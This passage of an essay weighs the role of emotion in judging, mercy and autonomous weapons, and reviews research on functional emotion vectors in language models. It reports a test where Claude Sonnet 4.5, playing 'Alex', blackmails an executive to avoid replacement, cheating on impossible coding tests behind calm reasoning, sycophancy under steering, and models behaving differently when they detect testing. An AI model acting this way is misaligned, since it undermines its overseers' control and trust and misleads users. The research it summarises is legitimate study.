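The philosopher Maibom, who wrote *The danger of ethics without empathy*, thinks the dispute depends on whether people can truly understand what matters to others without empathising with them. She draws on Adam Smith, who held that people grasp someone's suffering as suffering because it makes them suffer too. To deal with bias, Smith asked people to take the view of an impartial spectator, who knows all the relevant facts but has no stake in the outcome.

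Smith's method would have helped Batson's students, who could have imagined Sheri's feelings and then those of the child she would displace. But nobody can do this for a list of 500 children, and even someone who could would still need a principle for ranking them. Empathy is a poor way to decide who goes next, but it may teach people what it is like to wait in pain, which is a good reason to want it in whoever designs the list.

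### A war crimes appeal

Judges' feelings about a defendant are harder to study than their feelings about football, because real defendants differ in many ways at once. In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn therefore gave 31 US federal judges different versions of the same appeal, adapted from a real case about the wars in the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The judges had to decide whether to uphold the conviction.

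The main legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that the general had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Judges received either a precedent that required this proof, which favoured reversing the conviction, or one that didn't, which favoured upholding it. The researchers also varied how they described the general. He either deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

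The judges responded to the general's character but mostly not to the precedent. When the precedent favoured conviction, they always upheld the unrepentant general's conviction but upheld the repentant general's only about 40% of the time. Their written reasons never mentioned sympathy.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each of the four versions of the case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, 25 times. When the precedent favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the repentant general's conviction all 25 times and the unrepentant general's 24 times. It followed the precedent across all the versions, and the general's character made no reliable difference. Law students had behaved in much the same way when Spamann and Klöhn tested them. Posner and Saran also tried to prompt the model to decide more like a human judge, but failed.

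The 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, so fewer than eight, on average, saw each one. One result looks like chance, because the judges upheld the repentant general's conviction more often when the precedent called for reversing it than when it called for upholding it. The repentant general was also a Croat and the unrepentant one a Serb, so the judges may have been responding to more than remorse. Posner and Saran also point out that a judge could treat remorse as a clue to what the general had intended, which would make it legally relevant.

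The comparison with GPT-4o has limits too. The trial judgment and precedent were too long for the model, so it worked from summaries. The 100 runs also all came from one model, so they measure its consistency rather than how 100 independent judges would decide.

### A limit on damages

War crimes appeals are unusual, and a more ordinary case gave a different result. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges a case about a car accident. A woman was severely injured while her friend was driving. The court had already assessed her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

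Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a simple rule applies the law of the place of the accident. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

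In all 200 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the law that the researchers counted as correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

Sympathy for one friend or the other made no reliable difference to the judges' decisions overall, so this gap should not be read as a measure of emotional bias. There was a hint of an effect when Wyoming's rule required the cap. Every judge applied it if the driver was the more sympathetic friend, but only a third did if the injured woman was, though these groups were very small. Together, the two experiments leave it uncertain how often sympathy for a party sways judges.

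The judges did seem to dislike the cap. The law called for it in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were trying to do justice to a woman whose injuries the file described in gruesome detail. They distinguish the moral view that victims deserve full compensation from sympathy for a particular person. The two may be hard to separate, because reading about someone's disfigurement could make the cap seem unjust. But GPT-4o also tended to avoid the cap when Posner and Saran tested it on this case, so avoiding it does not by itself show pity.

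### Did the judges make mistakes?

On one reading, the judges got the law wrong. They had only 50 minutes, and some made factual or legal errors. If these had been real cases, a woman's compensation could have differed by half a million dollars depending on which judge she got.

On another reading, the judges used their discretion well. Legal realists hold that judges depart from the letter of the law for moral and practical reasons, and some think this helps the law develop and keeps the public willing to accept it. Dislike of damage caps is not peculiar to these judges, since 14 state supreme courts have struck them down.

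The second reading is more convincing for South Dakota than for Wyoming. South Dakota's standard leaves room for argument about which state has the closest connection to an accident, and the judges there avoided the cap more often. Wyoming's rule leaves no such room, so a judge who applied Nebraska law to a crash in Kansas broke the rule, even if the result was kinder. A court that strikes down a cap in an open judgment gives reasons that lawyers and other courts can examine. But a judge who quietly chooses the other state's law hides the real reason, as does one who upholds or reverses a conviction because of a general's remorse without mentioning it.

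*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes a lecture in which Posner asked whether anyone would want law students as judges, since they apply the law as rigidly as the models do. Most people would not, but one reason is probably that students are inexperienced with evidence, witnesses and difficult lawyers, which these experiments didn't test. Experience might teach judges when a rule produces an injustice, or it might only make them more confident about ignoring rules.

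Posner also pointed out that language models learn law largely from its "official story", the reasons judges give in their opinions. If sympathy influences decisions but never appears in the opinions, a model will learn how judges justify their decisions but not everything that led to them. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object on political grounds, arguing that using language models to decide what the law means is illegitimate because it cuts off human discretion. This objection would apply even to a model that never made a legal mistake.

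Consistency is also less of an advantage if different models disagree. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable opportunity if they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Two courts that used different models could therefore decide the same case in opposite ways, even if each court was consistent.

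Models can respond to emotional content as well. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding an emotion such as pride or fear to the description of a situation reversed up to 20% of seven models' yes-or-no moral judgements. More capable models were less susceptible.

Newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5. By September 2026 OpenAI was offering law firms a product built on GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). In the car accident case, the newest models Posner and Saran tested followed the law more closely than the older ones, so models released since may be at least as strict. Even if they are stricter, that would not settle whether a judge should ever depart from the rule.

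### Which influences are errors?

An incidental emotion, such as a judge's anger about a football defeat, gives no reason to decide a case one way or the other, because the defeat has no bearing on what a teenage defendant did or deserves. The judge's anger could raise an overly lenient sentence to the right length only by luck.

An integral emotion arises from the case itself, but it can still be a poor guide if its cause is irrelevant to the decision at hand or if the decision-maker has left out something equally important.

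| What influenced the decision | Kind of emotion | Was it an error? |
|---|---|---|
| LSU's unexpected defeat | Incidental | Yes. It had nothing to do with the defendant. |
| Sheri's suffering | Integral | Yes, if the list was fair. The other children were suffering too. |
| The general's remorse | Integral, if the judges felt sympathy | Probably, on the question of guilt. It could properly affect his punishment. |
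| The accident victim's injuries | Integral, if the judges felt pity | Contested. It depends on when a judge may put justice before the law. |

Courts can reduce the first kind of error without replacing judges with machines. Sentencing guidelines would limit how much a bad mood could affect a sentence, and a second judge who doesn't care about football could review it. These methods leave the judge free to respond to the defendant. Using a decision-maker without emotion would remove the contested influences as well as the plain errors, which would be an improvement only if those influences are errors too.

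### Mercy

Mercy here means treating someone less harshly than a rule or their own conduct would justify, out of concern for them. In 1988, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy raised the problem that mercy seems to have no place as a virtue separate from justice. If a prisoner's suffering is a good reason to release him, releasing him is a matter of justice, and every prisoner who suffers as much should get the same treatment. If it is not a good reason, an official who releases him anyway acts unjustly.

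Much of what people call mercy fits the first possibility. Aristotle used the word equity for what a good judge does when a law, because it is general, goes wrong in a case the lawmakers didn't foresee. The judge corrects the law as the lawmakers would have. A prison governor who delays a dying man's transfer so that he can say goodbye to the friend who nursed him may be correcting a rule in this way. The decision is fair if the governor gives the reason openly and would do the same for the next prisoner in the same position.

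A creditor can show mercy by forgiving a debt, and this gift wrongs no one because the money is the creditor's to give up. A judge doesn't have that freedom when sentencing, because the judge acts on behalf of the public and perhaps a victim. If a judge spares one burglar because his tears are moving and jails another who cries less easily, the second burglar has a legitimate complaint.

Equity requires balancing the law with the demands of justice, and some language models have been bad at this. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rules against what seemed just in the circumstances. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told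 to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, but still much more rigid than people.

The models' extreme responses to instructions suggest that they treated "follow the law" as an order to ignore everything else. A calm, sensible clerk would not do this, so a lack of emotion may not explain the models' behaviour. The models were also more consistent than people, so there is a trade-off between avoiding arbitrary differences in decisions and recognising exceptions.

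### Soldiers without fear or anger

The same disagreement arises over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that such weapons might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure that someone was an enemy. It would not seek revenge for a dead friend, or be prone to scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin thinks this helped cause the crew of an American warship to mistake an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft in 1988 and shoot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

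Arkin also cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Anger is a plausible cause, though it may not explain all of the difference, since heavy fighting can make soldiers both angrier and more violent. Arkin still wanted robots to have some equivalent of emotion, and proposed giving them an artificial form of guilt.

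Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on such weapons, reached the opposite conclusion in *Losing Humanity* (2012). It argued that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians and that robots would lack this restraint. Soldiers ordered by a dictator to fire on a crowd may refuse or even change sides, while a robot would carry out the order. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the organisation extended its case to policing and argued that letting a machine kill violates human dignity because a machine cannot understand the value of a life.

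The My Lai massacre of 1968 supports both sides. American soldiers murdered hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Some of the soldiers were angry at an unseen enemy whose mines and snipers had killed their comrades, but that anger was unrelated to anything those villagers had done. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot horrified by the killing in front of him, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers out.

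Fear is harder to classify. A soldier at a checkpoint who is afraid of an approaching car is responding to the car, so the fear is integral, but it may still make a family on its way home look like a threat. A machine's advantage here would come as much from being expendable as from being calm. If no soldiers or civilians were nearby, it could wait a few seconds longer, because nobody would die if it were wrong about the car.

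Neither side can prove its case from the record of human soldiers. Arkin compares soldiers to a machine that can reliably tell a farmer with a spade from a fighter with a rifle, but a machine could lack anger and still fail to tell them apart. Commanders have also planned many atrocities calmly, and a machine without anger would prevent those only if it could refuse an unlawful order. Human Rights Watch points to soldiers who hold their fire out of compassion, but nobody knows how often this happens because it seldom leaves any record.

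George Orwell was one soldier who did leave a record. During the Spanish Civil War he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. He held back partly because the trousers made the man seem a fellow creature. The laws of war allowed him to shoot but didn't require it, so his mercy broke no rule, unlike that of a judge who ignores a binding one. It might still have harmed someone else, since the man he spared could have shot one of Orwell's comrades the next day.

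## Do today's language models have anything that works like emotion?

A program deciding both prisoners' applications would not have just been to a funeral or had a quarrel, so it seems safe to assume that no mood could affect its decisions. The third step of the argument against automation is a similar assumption, that AI systems have no emotion. Researchers can now test that assumption in language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to act as assistants.

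In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for functional emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. These are states that affect behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything, a question the researchers did not address.

The way language models are trained gives good reason to expect something that works like emotion. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that registers anger will better predict what the customer writes next. Developers later train the model to play a helpful assistant, but they can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, and what the model has learned about people probably fills the gaps. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general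 readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's feelings affect how the character behaves.

### Finding an emotion vector

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, known as its activity. An emotion vector is a direction in this activity that corresponds to an emotion concept, so that the activity at any token can contain more or less of it. Sofroniew and colleagues found the vectors in five steps:

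1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate".
2. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity for each emotion, starting from the 50th token, when the emotion should have become clear.
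4. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which removed whatever the stories had in common.
5. They also removed the main patterns of activity that appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

For example, if one of the numbers averaged 7 in the desperate stories and 4 across all the emotions, the "desperate" vector would have a 3 in that position before the last step.

The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says that they feel great after taking some Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active, although only one digit had changed and the user still sounded cheerful.

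Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, also point in similar directions. The dimension along which the vectors vary most correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81), and another correlates with ratings of how intense it is (r = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this arrangement surprising, since a much simpler program that sorts words by meaning might produce the same one. It shows that the model has concepts of emotion, but the model could have these without having emotions, just as a person can understand jealousy without being jealous.

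### Steering

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activity while it was running, or subtracted them. This is called steering. If h is the activity at some token, v is the emotion vector and s is the strength, then:

new h = h + s × (typical length of h) × (v ÷ length of v)

At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as the model's typical activity. A negative strength pushes the activity away from the emotion.

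Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They scored each activity with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

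Brain damage and disgusting smells change people's emotions less precisely than this. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, by Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, points out that every component of a language model can be inspected. It adds that it is debatable whether the results can teach us anything about brains.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In the best-known experiment, the model played Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle 22% of the time. The paper reports this rate for this scenario, although Anthropic's summary gives it as the rate across a set of scenarios.

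The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the tests. They steered with "desperate" and "calm" separately:

| Test | Away from desperate | Toward desperate | Away from calm | Toward calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in one scenario (strength 0.05) | 0% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
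| Cheating on seven tasks (strength 0.1) | about 5% | about 70% | about 65% | about 10% |

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding some anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage over Kyle. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. The differences between vectors suggest that the results come from the particular emotion concept and not just from disturbing the model.

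Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail. When the unsteered model blackmailed Kyle, it usually expressed some ethical concern. With less nervousness, it wrote confidently, expressed few moral reservations, and once described using its leverage as "strategic excellence". Nervousness seems to have restrained the model, much as anticipated guilt restrains people in Baumeister and colleagues' theory. A simpler explanation is that the nervousness vector makes hesitant text more likely, and that a model that has just written doubts is less likely to write a threat.

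Steering the model toward desperation sometimes made it cheat without any sign of desperation in what it wrote. In one task, it had to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so it used a shortcut that gives wrong answers for other lists. Its written reasoning was calm and methodical. When the researchers reduced calm instead, the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters.

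A person checking the model's reasoning could easily have missed the first kind of cheating. Anthropic suggests monitoring the emotion vectors, so that a surge in the desperation vector would trigger extra checks. It also warns that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide the underlying state.

Adding the "calm" vector prevented blackmail, but adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" also generally made the model more likely to flatter users or give in to them. Subtracting these vectors made it harsher. For example, one user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened and asked what the model thought. Without steering, the model politely explained why coincidences are easy to remember and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With more of the "loving" vector, it called the paintings "a profound gift".

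### Whose desperation is it?

The blackmail results come from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released. The final version recognised that it was being tested so often that it almost never blackmailed anyone. The scenario is also contrived, since it gives the model a threat, a secret and a few minutes to act. The percentages show that the vectors can change what a model does, but not how often a deployed model would blackmail someone.

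It is also unclear whether the emotion belongs to the assistant. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read an email from Kyle begging a colleague to keep his secret, and again when the model, as Alex, planned the blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other person in the conversation, but none specific to the assistant. The same vectors also represent the emotions of characters in stories. People can imagine someone else's fear too, but they can then return to their own point of view.

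The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words, rather than a lasting mood. The researchers looked for a longer-lasting signal by training a detector on conversations in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something else. Depending on the type of conversation, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations.

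A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. A language model can look back at the bad news whenever it is relevant and may produce the sadness from scratch each time. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether this difference matters. It seems to matter more for moods than for brief emotions such as surprise.

### Other models

Several groups have looked for emotion vectors in models that anyone can download. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found directions in two such models that matched human ratings of pleasantness about as well as those in Claude (r = 0.76 and 0.83). The match with intensity was weaker, reaching 0.45 with stories written by one model but never exceeding 0.21 with stories written by the other. The study did not test steering.

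Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, tried to reproduce the emotion vector results from Claude in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. According to *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a post about the same work, the reproduction met nine of its 11 criteria. Steering strongly affected the model's preferences, but in the opposite direction from Claude's. Until someone explains this reversal, it would be unwise to assume that steering toward calm will make every model behave better.

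*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) compared removing the activity along eight emotion directions in two very small models with removing a random set of directions that changed the activity by a similar amount. Removing the emotion directions made the models worse at telling positive tweets from negative ones, by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than the random removal did. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Sorting tweets is very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone, but the comparison shows that some of the damage from this kind of intervention has nothing to do with emotion.

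Anthropic has since used similar measurements to assess newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview. *Model Welfare*, a set of notes on that assessment, mentions that signs of negative emotion preceded some of that model's cheating, which fits the earlier results but doesn't establish causation. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on later models, reports that the measurements for Mythos 5 showed more joy and less fear when the questioner claimed to be from Anthropic's model welfare team. The commentator suspects that training has led the model to display positive emotions when it detects that it is being tested.

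Training can change how active the vectors are. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training that followed text prediction made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active, and ones such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. Developers' choices therefore partly determine a model's emotional profile.

### Emotional words and moral ratings

An emotion mentioned in the description of a case can also influence a model's decision. For *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang took 4,678 situations from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones that divided opinion. They added an emotion to each, as in "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet." Seven models rated the original and altered versions from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable).

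Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, one of the smallest models, changed the most. Positive emotions raised them by an average of 1.21 points, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by only 0.12 and 0.24 points, respectively.

The researchers also used groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two not. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding an emotion sometimes led a model to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones. This happened in up to 20% of groups for the most susceptible model, and in 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1.

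Four people rated 100 of the forum situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, so on average they did not mark people down for negative feelings, as the models tended to. But four raters are too few to establish how people in general respond, and these four differed widely, with negative emotions lowering one person's average by 0.26 points and raising another's by 0.85.

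Saim and Jiang compare their results to the effect of mood on human judgement. The comparison is loose, because the emotion in their tests belongs to the person the model is judging, whereas in the experiments with bad smells and hypnosis it belonged to the judge. Someone's feelings about their own act can also be relevant to how we judge it. Remorse raised the models' ratings although it is unpleasant, and relief sometimes lowered them, perhaps because it suggests that the person expected to get into trouble. A sensible human judge might draw the same conclusions. The clearest errors are the reversals, because being proud of cheating doesn't make it reasonable to expect dinner as a reward.

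In 2025, by contrast, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen tested models on dilemmas from the same forum and found that the models overlooked emotional cues that people had relied on to reach their verdicts. The two findings are compatible, because a model may give too much weight to an emotion named in the first two words and too little to one that the reader has to infer from a long story. It might respond more sympathetically to a prisoner who writes that he is terrified of dying alone than to one whose file shows that he has no family or friends.

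The task matters too. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to decide a war crimes appeal, it ignored the general's remorse, but following the law gave it a reason to do so. The models in Saim and Jiang's study only had to rate how acceptable an act was.

### An angry model plays cards

If a model "gets angry" in one part of a conversation, the anger might affect an unrelated decision later. Ho, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) with the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that Damasio's laboratory designed for patients like Elliot. They asked a model to imagine and describe a scene that would cause happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, put the description into the conversation, and then had the model play 100 rounds. They tested four fairly small models with three ways of keeping track of earlier results, and ran 18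 games for each combination.

The models learned to prefer the good decks, and the imagined scenes made no significant difference on average. In a 2008 experiment that Ho and colleagues used as their template, people in a happy mood improved faster early in the game than people in a sad one.

Inducing anger affected some models. With the simplest way of tracking results, Qwen2.5-7B settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier than usual, while GPT-oss-20b took longer than usual. Neither change reliably led to better or worse play. Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues had earlier found that making a model "anxious" increased its exploration and bias in simpler decisions, so the effect of an induced emotion seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

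It isn't clear whether the models were still in an emotional state when they drew their cards. Ho and colleagues checked that the scenes had worked by asking each model to rate the emotion in its own description, but this shows only that the model could recognise what it had written. If Claude's vectors are typical, the state would fade once the scene stopped being relevant to the next words. This could explain why steering has large effects and imagined scenes have small ones, since steering keeps adding the vector even when it is irrelevant. Researchers could test whether the state lasted by measuring the emotion vectors during the game.

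### Integral, incidental or merely learned?

When the vectors become active without steering, they look most like integral emotion, which comes from the matter at hand. The "desperate" vector rose each time the model failed a programming test and fell after it cheated to pass. The "angry" vector rose when a user wanted help getting more money from young, poorer players of a game with gambling features.

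Steering is closer to incidental emotion. Like the hypnotised people's pang of disgust at the word "often", the added desperation comes from outside and carries no information about the case. So the best causal evidence concerns emotion that researchers added, while the evidence about emotion that arises by itself is mostly correlational. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, for example, those that produced more "desperate" activity also produced more blackmail. Steering away from desperation helps to connect the two kinds of evidence, because it reduces a state that the situation had caused, and blackmail then fell from 22% to zero. But subtracting the vector may have done more than cancel the desperation, by pushing the model into something like the opposite state.

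All of this could still be learned association. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, points out that human writing already connects fear and shame with what people do when they feel them. A model could learn these connections without having any emotional life. Steering wouldn't show whether it has one, because strengthening a concept that helps a model predict text will change the text it produces either way.

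Zare thinks an emotion would belong to the system itself only if something were at stake for it. A robot can't ignore a battery that is running down, but a model can ignore a sentence about one or contradict it a moment later. To have a lasting emotional character, a system would also need a past that changes how it responds, and a stable model of itself. The "desperate" vector once rose deep into a programming job, when Claude processed the fact that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget. The model might react the same way to a story about a character running out of time, so the rise isn't clear evidence of concern about its own situation.

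In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) use a different test, which doesn't require a body or conscious feeling. In their view, emotions help to interpret a situation and then reorganise how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the person to act, and these changes last for a while. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting, but they think its vectors are learned concepts that influence its output like any other part of the context, without reorganising anything.

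They are right that nobody has demonstrated such a reorganisation, but they go too far in saying it doesn't occur. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the model's behaviour, not its attention. The weight a language model gives to earlier words depends on its activity, so a vector that changes the activity could also change that weight. Researchers could test this by steering a model toward fear and measuring whether it gives more weight to the threatening parts of a document.

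Goldenberg and Gross also object that a single consistent vector for fear is unlike human fear, which produces different patterns in the brain on different occasions. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the vector is an average of 1,200 stories, and an average can be useful even if the individual cases vary a great deal.

Whether this counts as emotion still depends on which theory of emotion is right. If emotions are essentially evaluations, at least one model has something close to them, though it belongs to whichever character the model is portraying. The third step of the argument against automation needs defending, but rejecting it doesn't show that a model would judge well. None of these experiments tested whether functional emotions help a model notice what matters in an unfamiliar case.

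They cast doubt on the idea that a program would be free of moods. If a model were reviewing a long queue of applications for early release and had nearly used up its token budget, something like desperation might lead it to cut corners on the last few. This is speculation, since nobody has tested it. But it would be the same kind of unfairness that a governor's quarrel at breakfast could cause, and the model's stated reasons might show no sign of it.

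## Can a machine do the work of emotion by other means?

Whether language models have emotions matters less if a machine can manage without them. Psychologists and philosophers credit emotion with at least five jobs in human decisions:

- Valuing options: one way of handling a dying prisoner's application strikes the governor as better than another.
- Directing attention: pity keeps the governor's mind on the nurse's note.
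- Learning from outcomes: guilt about a late form changes what the governor does with the next one.
- Interrupting plans: alarm makes the governor drop the day's paperwork when the prisoner suddenly gets worse.
- Binding people to commitments: the prospect of guilt makes the governor's promises believable.

"Feeling" here means the experience of an emotion, such as what it is like to be afraid. A job that emotion does might need feeling, or it might need only a process with the same effects.

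Borotschnig (2025), in *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, takes the second view. He thinks emotions evolved as shortcuts that let animals act well enough when they had no time to work out the best action. He proposes a machine that attaches an emotional label to every event it stores. When a new situation resembles an old one, the machine applies the old label, combines it with its current needs and favours some actions over others. Borotschnig argues that such a simple system would feel nothing, and calls these machines "affective zombies". But his design is a thought experiment, so it can't show how well a machine would do these jobs.

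### Valuing options and learning from outcomes

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on the Iowa Gambling Task, Damasio's card game: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All five date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. Their training data might have included descriptions of the game, so the researchers reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs. For comparison, 120 people at two Chinese universities played the same 80-round version for money.

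All five models chose the good decks more often than the people did. Four of them came close to two standard programs for this kind of problem. One program usually picks the deck with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. The other, called upper confidence bound, picks the deck with the highest value of:

average result so far + c × √(ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of rounds played, n is the number of times the program has tried that deck, and c sets how much the program explores. The second term is larger for decks the program has rarely tried, so it keeps checking them.

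These two programs are better evidence than the language models that the game doesn't require emotion, because nobody would suspect a line of arithmetic of having emotions. A language model may have functional emotions, and Li's team didn't measure what was happening inside the models as they played. Neither the programs nor the models have a heart or sweat glands, so a player can do well without a body. This doesn't refute Damasio's hypothesis, which is about how people decide.

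The models also learned differently from people. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from the two good decks, which pay the same in the long run. Three models preferred the deck with rare penalties, and the other two preferred the one with frequent small penalties. Li and colleagues fitted a mathematical description of learning to the choices and found that the language models relied more on accumulated results than people did and stuck more consistently to whichever deck seemed best. This may be partly because each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their results, while people had to remember theirs.

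Another 120 people and the same models played a second game, the Cambridge Gambling Task. The computer hides a coin in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players see how many there are of each colour, guess the colour of the box with the coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points. People bet about a quarter of their points when the boxes were split six to four, and much more when the odds were better. The models nearly always guessed the more likely colour but adjusted their bets less. For example, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds, and scored highest. Gemini usually bet less than 30% and scored lower than people.

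Suppose a player has 100 points and a 60% chance of guessing right. Betting 90 leaves either 190 points or 10, which averages 118. Betting 25 leaves either 125 or 75, which averages 105. The larger bet has the higher average, but it loses nearly everything four times in ten. Li and colleagues treat the highest average as the best result, while noting that people who fail to adjust their bets often have conditions such as addiction or depression. Whether failing to adjust is a fault in a machine depends on what the points stand for, since betting 90% is harmless with play points but would be reckless with a hospital's budget.

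In both games every result is a number, and players know that more is better. The games therefore show that a machine can learn to get more of what has already been defined as good, but not how it could find out what is good, so they don't settle whether it can make moral judgements. A governor who sends a dying man to a hospice gets no score. Before a program could learn from the case, someone would have to decide whether parting the man from his friend counts as a loss, and how large a loss. The feedback may also never come, since a prisoner whom the governor wrongly refuses may die without anyone recording a mistake.

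### Directing attention

There is no simple formula for what a machine should notice. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that even a robot with sound ethical rules must work out which facts are relevant to those rules, and what the people around it believe and intend. The paper finds that this is surprisingly hard even in a very simple setting.

A language model can learn some of this from its training text, in which people constantly mention what matters to them. It can also read all 200 pages of a prisoner's file, so it has less need than a busy governor of something to keep it from skipping a page. But it still has to give the nurse's note enough weight. A functional emotion might help, and so might an ordinary learned association between dying and not wanting to be alone. Either could work without feeling, though nobody has shown that either does so reliably.

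### Storing an emotion and reviving it

In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) tried to build something like a somatic marker in a language model. Memory systems for these models usually store only a description of what happened. Glover's system also stores part of the model's internal activity during the event. He used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The system works in three steps:

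1. As the model reads about an experience, the system records the activity of an early layer, which reflects the setting, and of a late layer, which carries more of the emotional tone.
2. It finds the 50 features of the late-layer activity that most distinguish this experience from others, and combines them into an emotion vector.
3. When the early-layer activity in a new situation resembles the stored record, the system adds the vector to the late layer while the model writes.

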